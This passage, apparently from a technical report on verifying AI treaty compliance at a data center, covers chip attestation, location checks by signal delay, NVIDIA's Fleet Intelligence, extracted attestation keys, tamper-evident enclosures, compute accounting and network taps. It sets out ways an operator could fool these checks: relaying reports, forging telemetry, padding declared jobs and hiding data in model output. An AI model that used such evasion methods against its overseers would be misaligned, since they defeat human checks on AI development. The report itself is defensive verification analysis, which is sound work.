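An operator can also get past the whole chain with uncompromised hardware by relaying the verifier's request to another server. Suppose server A is running a forbidden program and server B is clean. The verifier sends a nonce to server A. The operator forwards it to server B and returns B's report as A's. The report has a valid certificate, the right nonce and approved measurements because it is a genuine report about server B.

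One remedy is to bind the report to the connection. Internet connections usually use a protocol called TLS, in which a server proves that it has a particular private key. In the draft by Spina and colleagues, the hardware's report contains a hash of the matching public key, or a similar commitment to it. The verifier checks the report, then confirms that the server it is connected to has the corresponding private key. If server A presents server B's report, the second check fails because A does not have B's private key. Mihalcea and colleagues consider this binding essential for every use they discuss, and cite a security flaw catalogued in 2026 as an example of what happens without it.

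The operator can respond by connecting the verifier directly to server B. Every check of the connection then passes, because the verifier is talking to the machine that signed the report, even though that is the wrong machine. Mihalcea and colleagues call this a diversion attack, and to prevent it they want the report bound to an identifier that the infrastructure provider gives to each machine. They also want attestation to supplement the usual check of a server's identity rather than replace it, so that an attacker has to defeat both.

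These goals come from a formal analysis of attested TLS connections by Sardar, Moustafa and Aura. In such an analysis, researchers describe the protocol and the attacker mathematically and check whether any sequence of messages can violate a stated goal. The results are only as reliable as the model's assumptions.

At the example site, the infrastructure provider is the suspect, so it cannot be trusted to assign identities. Inspectors could instead record the identity of each chip's built-in key when they install or first examine the chip. The signing device would then require one answer from each registered chip in every round. A clean server could no longer answer for a thousand others, because its chips have only their own identities. To provide every answer, the operator would need as many genuine, clean chips as it had registered, and its forbidden run would need additional, uncounted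 chips.

Once the verifier has stored a status key, scheduled messages need less protection against relay attacks, because only the registered device can sign them. The connection matters most at registration and when the signing device collects reports inside the building, where the operator owns every cable between the servers.

Identities based on keys fail if someone copies the key. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel) proposes recognizing GPUs by small differences in their hardware instead. Its prototype re-identified up to 100% of GPUs in small-scale tests, which is promising, but the tests were far smaller than a site with 100,000 GPUs.

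### Fleet Intelligence

NVIDIA already runs a chain of this kind at large scale. Its Fleet Intelligence service monitors data center GPUs and checks that their firmware is genuine. NVIDIA first announced it as an optional service that customers would install themselves. It became generally available in May 2026, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026).

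On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would make the service compulsory for neoclouds (companies that rent out GPUs over the internet) outside the United States. The company said it aimed to help combat "possible smuggling and diversion" (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* had already reported that cloud providers in Southeast Asia had to join a monitoring program to become official partners.

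The service covers more than 100,000 GPUs, about as many as the example site has. The records are meant to help customers in audits by the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) points out that NVIDIA has not said when the requirement starts, which chips it covers or what happens to a company that refuses.

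NVIDIA describes the tool as a small open-source program, called an agent, that runs on each server, whereas Udinmwen (2026), in *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, describes it as something operators must install in hardware. For the integrity check, the agent collects measurements that the GPU has signed with its built-in key and sends them to the Remote Attestation Service. The service compares them with reference values from NVIDIA's firmware builds and returns a pass or a fail. In MITRE's terms, the vendor's service is the trust anchor.

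The agent collects much more than this signed evidence, and the rest has weaker protection.

| Information | How it reaches NVIDIA | What protects it |
|---|---|---|
| GPU firmware measurements | The GPU signs them and the agent forwards them | The GPU's built-in key |
| Serial numbers, IP addresses, driver and software versions | The agent reads them on the server | The agent's access token |
| Clock speeds, memory use, temperatures, errors | The driver and monitoring software pass them to the agent | The agent's access token |
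| Name of the site | The operator enters it when enrolling the agent | The agent's access token |

NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale* explains why NVIDIA collects each item, and the reason is mostly maintenance. Some of the items would also interest a treaty verifier. For example, a GPU whose memory is full and whose clock runs at top speed for weeks could be training a model. But according to NVIDIA's *Architecture*, these readings pass through the driver and other programs on the operator's server before the agent sends them, so an operator with full control of that server could change them.

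The access token does not prevent this. NVIDIA's *Usage* explains that the agent receives the token at enrollment, stores it on the server and uses it for later exports. The token identifies the customer whose agent is supposed to be sending the data. An operator who copied it into a modified agent could send invented readings under that customer's name.

NVIDIA can also sign a list of a customer's GPUs. It recommends these signed inventory reports for audits and regulators because any third party can check, for example with the open-source tool Cosign, that the service produced the file and that nobody has changed it. However, the signature is NVIDIA's and covers whatever the service had on record. According to NVIDIA's *Inventory*, the site names come from the operator's agent, and customers can no longer assign them through the service's web pages. If the operator labels a GPU "Malaysia",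 a signed report can repeat that label even if the GPU is somewhere else.

### How well a delay locates a chip

The time a chip takes to answer a signal is a better source for the location. The Decoder, citing Reuters, describes an NVIDIA system that measures the delay between GPUs and the company's servers. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains the general method, in which a "landmark" server at a known place sends a signal and the chip replies with its authenticated identity.

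Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If the answer arrives t milliseconds after the question, the chip is therefore at most this far from the server:

distance ≤ 100 km × t

If a chip answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 5 milliseconds, it is at most 500 kilometers away. It cannot be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,500 kilometers away, because an answer from there would take at least 25 milliseconds. An operator can make a chip seem further away by delaying its answer. But the operator cannot make the signal travel faster, so to make a distant chip seem close, it would need a copy of the chip's key near the server.

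Cable detours and the time the chip takes to sign its answer make the estimate less precise. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 kilometers) at best, according to Voltgrid News, which cites a report in Tech Times. That distance adds about a third of a millisecond to the round trip. The method can show that a chip is not in a distant country, but it cannot reliably distinguish two data centers in the same city. It would also struggle to distinguish Singapore from Johor Bahru in Malaysia, about 15 miles away. The method cannot show who is using a chip over the internet.

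CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) nevertheless finds delay measurements more robust than inventory software, video inspections or asking owners to send chips in. It recommends a central system of such measurements, with physical inspections to follow up on leads. CSET expects this to help enforcement at a feasible but "non-trivial" cost, and argues that the method's shortcomings have received too little attention. It wants a certified third party to run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest. NVIDIA's arrangement doesn't meet this condition, because NVIDIA both sells the chips and runs the service that checks them.

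### Fleet Intelligence as a heartbeat

Fleet Intelligence does fairly well on authenticity, because the evidence comes from a key in the GPU and the agent can fetch nonces from an address at NVIDIA. But NVIDIA supports attestation only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, so a site full of older Hopper chips could send readings but no signed evidence. NVIDIA's *RPM Installation* adds that attestation in this service is for systems outside confidential computing mode, the mode in which a GPU shields its work from the server's administrator. A pass therefore means that the GPU is genuine and has approved firmware, but not that the programs on it are protected from the operator.

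NVIDIA's *Configuration* gives a default of one attestation every 24 hours, while the example site sends a status message every ten minutes. The operator can shorten the attestation interval to five minutes, but can also turn attestation off with a single setting. During the 11.6 days of a forbidden run of 10²⁶ operations, the example site's GPUs would pass 11 or 12 daily checks, since training a model does not change their firmware.

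Another command removes a server from the service, after which its agent sends nothing. The new requirement may make this a breach of contract, but NVIDIA has not announced a reporting window or how it would respond if a server stopped reporting. The inventory reports would not reliably reveal a temporary absence either. NVIDIA's *Get inventory report* states that each entry has an original enrollment date, which stays the same if a server leaves and returns, and a removal date, which appears only while the server is absent. A server that left for a month and came back would look in these two fields as if it had never left. To detect such absences, a regulator would have to collect reports regularly and compare them.

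A regulator could use existing hardware to get much closer to the scheme in the example. It would need to send its own nonces every ten minutes, receive the GPUs' signed evidence directly, keep its own list of registered chips and treat a missing reply as a warning. A separate attested program would have to produce the status messages, because the GPU's evidence contains no statement about a rule. NVIDIA would still supply the certificates and the reference values. The US government could probably accept this reliance on NVIDIA when checking a cloud company in Malaysia, but China would have little reason to accept it when checking a data center in Texas.

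## When the data center's owner attacks the hardware

A maker's certificate shows that a secret key belongs to a genuine chip, but not that the chip still holds the only copy. An operator that extracted the signing key at the example site could use it on a laptop to sign false messages that pass all the verifier's checks. It could forge all 52,560 messages in a year with that one key.

### What commercial attestation leaves out

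MITRE leaves defense against physical attacks to the cloud provider. It also assumes that the hardware works as specified and that nobody has stolen the keys that sign attestation reports. It acknowledges that its framework cannot detect forged measurements if an attacker has compromised the hardware root of trust.

*TEE Anchor* (2026), a paper on defenses against physical attacks, notes that machines in tightly guarded places such as cloud data centers resist such attacks better. That holds for attacks by outsiders, but at the example site the guards work for the operator, which is the suspect. They could keep inspectors out while the operator's engineers took the signing device apart.

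### Keys that researchers have recovered

Since 2025, researchers with physical access to servers have recovered attestation keys from current processors. One such attack, TEE.fail, came from a team that included researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and the newer Xeon 6 as affected. The attack also works against AMD's SEV-SNP. SecurityWeek reported that TEE.fail breaks GPU attestation too, because NVIDIA's confidential computing relies on the host processor as its trust anchor.

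Intel replied that such attacks remain outside the scope of its protection. AMD took the same position in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and planned no mitigations. It gave the same answer to another team's physical attack in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*. However, AMD released mitigations in December 2025 for a physical attack described in its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, even though it considered that attack out of scope.

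Buyers could easily have expected more protection against physical attacks than they got. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) quotes NVIDIA's claim to protect even against "anyone with physical access to the servers". The article reports that more than a dozen other organizations gave similarly confusing, misleading or false assurances.

Some blockchain networks already face the treaty's problem, because they let strangers join with their own servers and must treat each owner as a possible attacker. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes how the TEE.fail attack affected them. The researchers forged an Intel report with nonsensical measurements, and it still verified as "UpToDate", Intel's highest trust level. Updating the processor's internal code cannot fix the weakness. According to the same source, the attack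 takes about 15 minutes. Kohnhäuser and Gabmeyer assumed that physical attacks take hours to weeks, and the example site's 20-minute reporting window depends on such attacks being slow.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that recovered the root attestation secret of AMD's EPYC Milan processors. Anyone with this secret could sign as if the chip had the newest firmware, so requiring a minimum firmware version would not prevent the forgery. In September, The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reported a further physical attack on Intel and AMD servers.

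For a treaty, an ordinary server processor therefore seems a poor place to keep the signing key. A small dedicated device with its own physical protection would be better. Chip makers are working on suitable parts. According to Amir (2026), in *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*, AMD is adding protection against physical attacks to some of its chips, though apparently its reprogrammable Versal chips rather than its server processors.

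### Companies, groups and states

How much protection the device needs depends on who attacks it. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, sorts attackers into three tiers.

| Attacker | Likely attacks | Standard of protection |
|---|---|---|
| Company avoiding costs or reporting duties | Mostly software: altered firmware, disguised workloads | Cheating costs more than complying |
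| Well-funded non-state group in a permissive country | Selected physical attacks with equipment on the open market | Cheating costs more than complying |
| State with semiconductor laboratories | Changes to individual chips, and backdoors added during design or manufacture | Any attack leaves evidence that inspectors can find |

The first row looks too optimistic. University researchers had recovered keys from current processors months before Ansari's paper appeared. A company with 100,000 AI chips has more money than a university laboratory and can open its own servers whenever it likes.

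The owner's staff may be a bigger obstacle. In *Part II* of a three-part study of secure AI hardware, Petrie and Aarne (2025) expect a cheating company to involve only a few trusted employees, for fear of whistleblowers, and to tamper with few enough devices that it could report them as lost. But larger groups can also keep secrets. Petrie and Aarne point out that dozens of Volkswagen employees took part in the deception over emissions tests. A state could assign hundreds of specialists to an attack.

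Ansari concludes that governance hardware does not have to withstand every attack. Even a state would find it implausibly expensive to open and alter thousands of chips one by one. If each attack also leaves traces, inspectors can detect the tampering later, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency relies on seals and accounting to reveal diversion of nuclear material. Petrie and Aarne likewise consider evidence of tampering sufficient for verification, as long as nobody could tamper with many devices unnoticed.

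### What inspectors must see, and how soon

Random inspections work well for the AI chips because a large run needs many of them. If the operator has tampered with 1,000 of its 100,000 chips, inspectors who examine 300 at random have a 95% chance of finding at least one that was tampered with. Those 1,000 chips would need more than three years to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations, and the tampering would have to go undetected through a dozen quarterly inspections.

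The operator needs to break only one signing device, so inspectors have to examine that device on every visit and know what to look for. Some attacks leave the processor unmarked, so the evidence must come from a seal, the wall of an enclosure or a camera recording. To recognize a substitute seal, inspectors need a record of the original, such as close-up photographs of a random pattern in its material. Petrie and Aarne note that some Cold War seals can apparently be defeated, and they recommend combining several kinds of protection.

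An inspector can also use the chain of messages to test the device, by connecting directly to it and requesting the hash of its last message. If the operator has been signing messages on a laptop instead, the device's history will probably differ from the verifier's. An operator with a complete copy of the device could present the copy, so the inspector also has to confirm that the device is the original.

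Inspecting in time is harder. An operator that stole the key just after a quarterly inspection could use the whole site to finish almost eight runs of 10²⁶ operations before the next. If inspectors instead came unannounced, at random times averaging once a month, the chance of a visit during any one run would be 32%. With weekly visits on average, it would be 81%.

Late evidence of tampering can still deter a state that fears being caught. But it doesn't undo the violation, because by then the operator has a trained model that it can copy and hide. Tamper evidence is therefore a reasonable standard when the penalty outweighs the value of one successful training run. If a single forbidden model would be a disaster, the verifier needs to learn of the tampering within days, through cameras or sensors that report continuously.

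### Enclosures that react to a break-in

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), a proposed addition to AI chips, could provide such a warning. Petrie and Aarne describe a small, openly published "guarantee processor" that checks how the chip is used and signs the result, and a secure enclosure that protects both the processor and the chip from tampering.

A tamper-responsive enclosure reacts to a break-in, whereas a tamper-evident one only records it. For example, the wall of a tamper-responsive enclosure can contain a mesh of conductors whose electrical properties change when somebody cuts into it. Sensors with their own battery detect the change, and the device erases its keys. Another design derives the key from the physical properties of the wall, so that damage to the wall destroys the key. This design needs no battery, but it may react too slowly unless the enclosure also has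 active sensors.

Erasing the key works well for a heartbeat because the device can no longer sign messages, so they stop and the rule for silence applies. Petrie and Aarne suggest a similar combination, in which each chip frequently sends an "all OK" signal and somebody investigates any chip that misses one. For a promise about future use, the enclosure would also have to disable the AI chip permanently. Otherwise, a state that no longer cared about being caught could break in and keep computing.

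Petrie and Aarne found four devices on sale with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for cryptographic hardware. They knew of no public reports of anyone breaking these devices, although researchers had broken an older IBM model. They still think that states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate. A state that helps design the enclosure could also steer the design toward a weakness that its laboratories know how to exploit.

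Heat and repairs make it difficult to enclose the AI chips. A single chip can give off 1,200 watts, so air or liquid has to pass through the enclosure's wall. Larger enclosures are quicker to develop but need opening more often. If each held a rack of 72 chips, the 450 chips that fail every year would be spread over more than a quarter of the site's 1,389 racks, and every repair would give the operator an excuse to open an enclosure. With spare chips in each rack, the enclosure could stay closed after a few failures.

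A separate signing device avoids most of this, because it uses little power and rarely needs repair. Its enclosure protects the key but not the readings from outside. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a tamper-evident enclosure for AI chips could be ready in one to three years. They expect that if makers had to build flexHEG into the chips, it would take roughly four to eight years for such chips to replace the older ones in leading AI development.

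### After a key is stolen

Once the verifier knows about a theft, it can revoke the key by removing the public key from its list. It then rejects every signature made with the stolen key, starting with the next message. Revocation doesn't help while only the operator knows about the theft.

Short-lived keys limit the damage from some thefts. MITRE recommends credentials that expire soon and that a machine can renew only by passing attestation again. If the operator has copied only a status key, a restart and a new attestation make the copy useless. An operator that has the attestation key, however, can approve a new status key on its laptop and continue the fraud after each renewal.

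The verifier also needs its own revocation list, because a verifier that relied on Intel's rating would have accepted the forged TDX report. The treaty should let the verifier reject a whole generation of processors when researchers break its security, and give operators a fixed time to install replacements. Otherwise, the verifier would have to choose between accepting keys that anyone might have stolen and immediately losing every site that uses those processors.

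Revoking a key also casts doubt on the messages it has already signed. If inspectors find a broken seal that they last saw intact 91 days earlier, any of the 13,104 messages since then could be false. Older messages can be disputed too, because an operator could deliberately leak its own key and then argue that a thief wrote last year's report of a violation.

Forward-secure signatures protect messages from before the theft. The device changes its secret key regularly while the public key stays the same. In a simple version with a new key each day, the device starts with a random secret s₁ and computes:

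- Randomness for day t's key pair = H("key" ‖ sₜ)
- Secret for the next day: sₜ₊₁ = H("next" ‖ sₜ)

It then erases sₜ and the old signing key. Someone who steals the secret on day 200 can compute the keys for day 201 and after, but to get the key for day 199, they would have to run the hash function backwards, which is infeasible.

To keep the public key constant, the device computes all 365 public keys for the year in advance and combines them in a hash tree, as LMS and XMSS do. Each day's key comes with nine hashes (288 bytes) that link it to the value at the top of the tree.

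At the example site, forward security would mainly help to settle disputes, because the verifier already has its own copies of the earlier messages. Other treaty members could still believe a report from day 150 after a theft on day 200, provided they knew that the theft had not happened earlier and that the device had erased its old secrets. The erasure is hard to establish when the suspect owns the building. Forward security does not cover the attestation key in today's processors, because the maker builds it in permanently. A thief who stole that key could certify an invented status key for an earlier date, and only the verifier's record of registered keys would expose the fraud.

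### Two devices from two states

If the two states each supply a signing device and every message needs both signatures, neither state can produce a valid message alone. But the operator's state can make its own device sign anything, so only the device built by the verifier's side protects the verifier.

The second signature mainly protects the operator. With only one device, the verifier's state could build in a hidden command that makes the device report a violation that never happened. If the operator's device contradicts the report, other treaty members have a reason to investigate.

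To compare the possible rules, suppose the operator has a 5% chance of secretly breaking any device that its own side didn't build. Each device independently fails to deliver one message in a thousand, and two invalid messages in a row cause an alarm. The last two rules add a third device, from a neutral country.

| Required signatures | Chance that the operator can pass off a false report | False alarms per year |
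|---|---|---|
| Verifier's device alone | 5% | 0.05 |
| Both states' devices | 5% | 0.21 |
| Any two of the three devices | 9.75% | Close to 0 |
| All three devices | 0.25% | 0.47 |

A majority rule tolerates faults well but weakens security, because the operator already controls one vote and needs only one more. Petrie and Aarne suggest using three processors from different makers and taking a vote when they disagree, which works well when the makers are equally trustworthy. Here, requiring all three signatures is safer, though it causes a false alarm about every two years. The figures assume that nothing affects several devices at once, so a shared cable or a common software flaw would make them worse.

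If there are two devices, each should send its signed report directly to the verifier without waiting for the other. Otherwise, the operator's device could block a damaging report by not signing it.

| Operator's device | Verifier's device | Possible explanations | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant | Compliant | The site is compliant, or the operator has deceived or broken the verifier's device | Accept the message |
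| Compliant | Violation | A real violation, a fault or a false accusation | Compare the readings that each device used |
| Silent | Compliant | A fault or obstruction | Apply the rule for silence |
| Silent | Violation | A real violation that the operator's state won't confirm, or a false accusation during a fault | Send inspectors at once |
| Compliant | Silent | A fault, an attack on the device, or a provocation by the verifier's state | Apply the rule for silence and install a sealed spare |

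When two devices disagree, their signatures alone can't show which one is wrong, but the readings they received might. Each device should run the same published program and sign a hash of the readings it received. If the hashes match, anyone with access to the readings can rerun the program and see which device gave the wrong answer. If the hashes differ, inspectors have to find out whether the operator sent the devices different data or one of the devices misreported what it received.

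When a device stops sending messages, it is harder to tell who is responsible. Petrie and Aarne warn that using several processors may allow a single compromised one to sabotage the chips. The verifier's state could likewise silence its own device to create a pretext for sanctions. A stock of sealed spares on site would help, especially if the operator could pick one at random and install it on camera. If several spares in a row stopped sending messages while the other device kept working, treaty members would have reason to suspect the state that built the spares.

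Ansari discusses a related proposal in which a large training run could start only after several parties have signed their approval. No prototype exists, and nobody has settled what should happen if one party does not respond. With status messages, a missing signature leads first to questions and inspections and does not stop the machines.

### Doing without a shared chip

Each state can trust its own signing device, but both devices still take readings from the same GPUs. Cankaya and colleagues reject this kind of dependence and designed their monitoring system to work without mutually trusted processors. The argument against shared chips is that their maker could hide a backdoor that is very hard to find. Researchers have shown that a factory can do this by changing only the chemical treatment of a few transistors. The layout stays the same, and even an electron microscope is unlikely to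 reveal the change. Specialists in nuclear arms control have tried for three decades to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

Alternatively, each side could use processors that it alone trusts and compare its results with the other side's. The only parts both sides would need to inspect are simple optical ones, which copy a signal or let it travel in only one direction and contain no circuits that could hide a program. Network taps, which record traffic between machines, would replace the chips' own reports as the main evidence.

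Petrie and Aarne are more hopeful about shared hardware. They would publish the design of the guarantee processor and let outsiders compare it with scans of randomly chosen chips. They also suggest reprogrammable chips, whose regular structure may be easier to check. These measures would make a backdoor harder to insert, but a scan can miss altered transistors, so a clean scan would not prove that a chip has no backdoor.

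For a treaty between rivals, the case against relying on shared chips seems stronger, at least for chips as complex as GPUs. But a verifier that compares results from separate processors would still need seals, cameras and regular visits, because the operator could reroute a cable around the optical parts or replace them after an inspection.

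## Whether an authentic report is a true one

Even a signing device that nobody has opened or copied can send a false report, because it signs whatever readings reach it. Suppose it gets the site's electricity use from a meter on the main supply cable, and the operator runs 1,000 chips from a separate generator. The meter and the device both work correctly, but the report understates the site's electricity use. For this reason, Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors may have to look for hidden power cables and unmetered generators.

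The operator can also change a reading on its way from the sensor to the signing device. A sealed sensor that signs with its own key prevents this, but the operator can still tamper with what the sensor measures. For example, they could tape an ice pack to a thermometer, which would then sign a falsely low temperature. Labels are even easier to falsify, since the operator supplies them and can label a training run as customer service. The verifier therefore needs a second source of evidence that would contradict a false reading or label.

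### What a device can observe

The risk of a false report depends on the claim it contains. The claims in this table range from one a device can observe almost directly to one it cannot observe at all.

| Claim | What the device observes | How the report can still be false |
|---|---|---|
| This chip is on | The chip signs a new nonce | Hardly at all, but a chip that doesn't answer may also be on |
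| It started with approved software | Hashes of each program at startup | The operator changes the software afterwards |
| It is in this region | The delay before the chip answers | A copy of its key answers from somewhere closer |
| It did this much computing | Running time and power draw | The chip worked more efficiently than the verifier assumed |
| It only answered customers' questions | Patterns in power, memory use and traffic | The operator disguises training as something else |
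| Nobody trained a forbidden model | Nothing directly | Any of the above, or training on chips that the device does not cover |

The example site's rule against undeclared training is at the bottom of the table. A device can observe that something happened on one chip, but compliance with this rule depends on what every chip did at every minute. The verifier can only infer compliance, by showing that permitted work accounts for nearly all the computing the site could have done.

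A treaty can sometimes replace a claim with one that is easier to check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers limits on the speed of the cables between groups of chips especially promising. In its example, each group has 128 chips with fast links to each other, but the group's link to the outside can carry only text answers, not the much larger updates that chips exchange when they train a model together. The site would have 782 such groups, and its devices would report cable speeds instead of classifying programs by purpose. However, the site could no longer do large training runs, even ones it had properly declared.

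### Certificates that have to add up

Baker and colleagues describe how the AI chips themselves could record what they run. For each job, they would sign a workload certificate, a statement of which code, model and data produced which result. (It has nothing to do with the manufacturer's certificate for a key.) The process could work like this:

1. The operator loads a job and declares whether it is training or inference, which means running a finished model. It also declares where in memory the model and the data will be.
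2. The chips' system software compares this declaration with the code and with the data as the job runs. Secure boot, a feature that lets a chip start only with approved system software, stops the operator from replacing the software that does the checking.
3. The chips sign a certificate containing hashes of the code, model and data, together with the chip-hours used. One chip running for one hour is one chip-hour.
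4. A counter that cannot go down increases by one, so the verifier can tell if a certificate is missing.

The comparison in step 2 is the hardest part. The operator could encode a forbidden model in output that looks harmless, so checking what leaves the chips isn't enough. It could also generate training data inside the cluster, where checks on incoming files would miss it. Baker and colleagues list recognizing disguised models and data as an open problem, and they know of only a limited, open-source version of the certificates. The scheme also needs AI chips that can resist tampering by their owner, and current ones probably cannot.

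Compute accounting is a further check against missing certificates. The verifier adds up the chip-hours on all the certificates and compares the total with what the site's chips could have done. The example site's 100,000 chips have 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. At top speed, a forbidden run of 10²⁶ operations takes 27.8 million of them. Suppose the operator accounts for June as follows:

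| Use | Chip-hours (millions) |
|---|---|
| Answering customers' questions | 48 |
| Declared training | 12 |
| Scientific simulations | 2 |
| Chips switched off or under repair | 3 |
| Total explained | 65 |
| Site's capacity | 72 |
| Unexplained | 7 |

Seven million chip-hours are enough for 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, a quarter of the forbidden run. The operator could finish the run by leaving that many hours unexplained in each of four months. Doing it all in June would leave 39% of the site's capacity for that month unexplained, which would be obvious. Over a year, though, the run takes only 3.2% of the site's 876 million chip-hours. The verifier therefore has to add up the unexplained hours from month to month and keep its own measurement errors well below 3%.

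That kind of accuracy is hard to reach, because a chip's running time does not show how much work it did. Utilization, the share of a chip's top speed that a program achieves, ranges from under 1% to around 90%, according to Baker and colleagues. One of their methods converts declared work into chip-hours by assuming a utilization:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (top speed per hour × assumed utilization)

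Suppose the operator declares a job of 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations and the verifier assumes a utilization of 50%. The verifier would then expect the job to take 20 million chip-hours. If the operator achieved 60%, the job took only 16.7 million, and the operator could use the other 3.3 million for secret work. If an honest operator achieved only 40%, the job took 25 million, and the operator would appear to be hiding 5 million. Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier assume a high utilization and, if necessary, help honest operators reach it.

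The verifier could instead estimate the number of operations from the chips' power draw, but the energy used per operation depends on the program, the clock speed and the temperature, among other things. A third method compares the pattern of power use over time with the pattern that the declared job should produce. It could catch an operator whose engineers had found an unexpectedly efficient way to run a job, if the change also altered the power pattern.

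The operator can also fill a gap with invented work. It could submit nearly the same job twice, pad a program with instructions that never run, or claim that a large model produced answers that a small one could predict. Baker and colleagues consider padding the hardest of these to detect.

The main defense is to rerun random parts of the declared jobs on computers that the verifier trusts. During a declared training run, for example, the operator saves a copy of the model at regular checkpoints. The verifier repeats the training from one checkpoint to the next and checks whether the resulting model is roughly the same. An operator could pass this test with a program that only pretends to train and instead copies finished model weights (the numbers that make up a model) out of the supposed training data. The rerun would copy the same weights, so the results would match perfectly. The verifier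 therefore also has to check that the program has the structure of real training, and that the starting weights and the order of the data were random. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that these checks are heuristics with limited experimental testing, so someone may find a way around them.

### Recording traffic for later checks

A different approach is to watch the site's cables. The system that Cankaya and colleagues designed to avoid mutually trusted processors places network taps where the site's network meets the outside world. Cankaya's overview describes how the verifier would use the records:

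1. The taps hash the traffic in small groups of packets and send the hashes to the verifier, while the operator checks that nothing else goes out.
2. The operator stores the traffic itself, with notes on which request each part belongs to.
3. At any later time, the verifier picks some hashes at random and demands the traffic behind them.
4. The operator feeds this traffic into isolated computers at the site, which check that it matches the hashes.
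5. These computers rerun the AI job that supposedly produced the traffic. They check whether the output is the same and whether the rules allowed the job.

With this method, the 14:20 message can contain a commitment instead of a statement that the site is compliant. The commitment is a hash that fixes the traffic since 14:10 without revealing it. The operator cannot later find different traffic with the same hash, so by 14:20 it is bound to a record it may have to defend months later.

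The delay lets the verifier examine old records with new software. Cankaya points out that a cheating operator would have to guess which tricks future software will miss. But the verifier may learn of a violation only after the operator has used the forbidden model.

The operator fails the check outright if it can't produce the traffic or if the traffic doesn't match its hash. If the traffic matches but the rerun gives a different output, the operator may have lied about the job or there may be a technical fault, so Cankaya calls for an investigation.

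Reruns should match exactly, because otherwise an operator could blame rounding for a suspicious difference. AI chips round their results, and adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. According to Cankaya, a rerun can reproduce the original arithmetic exactly if the operator records the following:

- the type of chip
- the exact model weights
- the software versions
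- how the operator split the work among chips
- how many requests the chips processed together

Only the number of requests changes while a model is in service, so the extra record is small. The rerun can even use a GPU that the verifier doesn't trust, as long as nobody gives that GPU the operator's claimed output. Without an answer to copy, a rigged GPU would have to do the real computation to get a match.

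Storage is affordable. Cankaya and colleagues assume a site with 100,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. In the most wasteful case, every token travels in its own packet and every packet gets its own hash. Each year, the verifier would then have to store 200 petabytes of hashes, and the operator 1,260 petabytes of traffic. Hard drives for the traffic would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data center. Hashing 100 packets at a time would cut the verifier's storage to 2 petabytes a year.

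Taps at the edge of the site cannot detect a training run inside it. They are meant to prevent the operator from getting the results out unnoticed, but the operator may be able to hide them in ordinary output. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that if reruns are not exact, an operator could hide about 0.1 bits in each token. At the example site, this could add up to 20 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under five days. Exact reruns would close most of this gap. The operator could still leak a little by faking hardware failures, since when an answer breaks off can carry information. Cankaya and colleagues estimate this leak at about one kilobit a day for a site twice as large.

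The design also relies on guards and sensors to stop data from bypassing the taps. The operator could send data by radio or through the power lines, or have someone carry out a disk. Cankaya thinks it is much more realistic to hold hidden signals below a few kilobits per second than to eliminate them. At one kilobit per second, sending out a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years. Small results could still get out, such as a secret model's answer to a single question.

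Cankaya and colleagues designed their device for sites that serve customers. Monitoring a large training run would require a perimeter around the whole cluster or taps on the links between its chips. Baker and colleagues estimate that a single tap on those links could fill a one-terabyte drive within ten seconds, so the taps would have to record random samples. Cankaya and colleagues have simulated part of their device in software at 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data center carries 100 gigabits a second. Comparable hardware has handled the higher speed, but Cankaya and colleagues still call for a demonstration of the complete device.

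### One message for 100,000 chips

The status message has room only for a 32-byte hash of the combined report from all the site's devices. If the signing device computes that hash as the root of a hash tree, the verifier can check a single chip's entry without receiving the other 99,999 entries.

Each registered chip gets a fixed slot in a tree of depth 17, which has 2¹⁷ (131,072) slots. The device fills the unused slots with a standard value, then combines the entries' hashes in pairs, as LMS and XMSS do with one-time keys. After 17 rounds, a single value called the root is left, and it goes into the message.

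To check the chip in slot 70,001, the verifier asks for that chip's entry and for the hash that the device paired with it in each of the 17 rounds. At 32 bytes each, these hashes form a 544-byte proof. The verifier hashes the entry, combines it with the 17 hashes in order, and compares the result with the root in the signed message. If they match, the entry was part of the 14:20 report. The operator cannot swap in a different entry afterwards, because the hash function is collision-resistant. The device should mark entries and pairs differently before hashing them, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as an entry.

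If each entry is one kilobyte, the full list takes up 100 megabytes per message, while a sample of 300 entries with their proofs takes up less than half a megabyte.

The tree can also help with compute accounting. The device attaches each chip's hours to its entry. At every pairing, it hashes the two subtotals along with the two hashes and passes the sum of the subtotals upwards, so the root comes with a total for the whole site. Each chip's proof grows by 17 eight-byte numbers, and the verifier can use it to confirm that the total includes that chip's hours.

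The verifier must choose its sample after it receives the signed root. If the operator knew the sample in advance, it could make those entries true and falsify the rest. The verifier must also compare each chosen entry with other evidence, for example by rerunning part of the job, because the proof shows only that nobody has changed the entry since 14:20.

If a share p of the entries is false and the verifier checks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false entry is:

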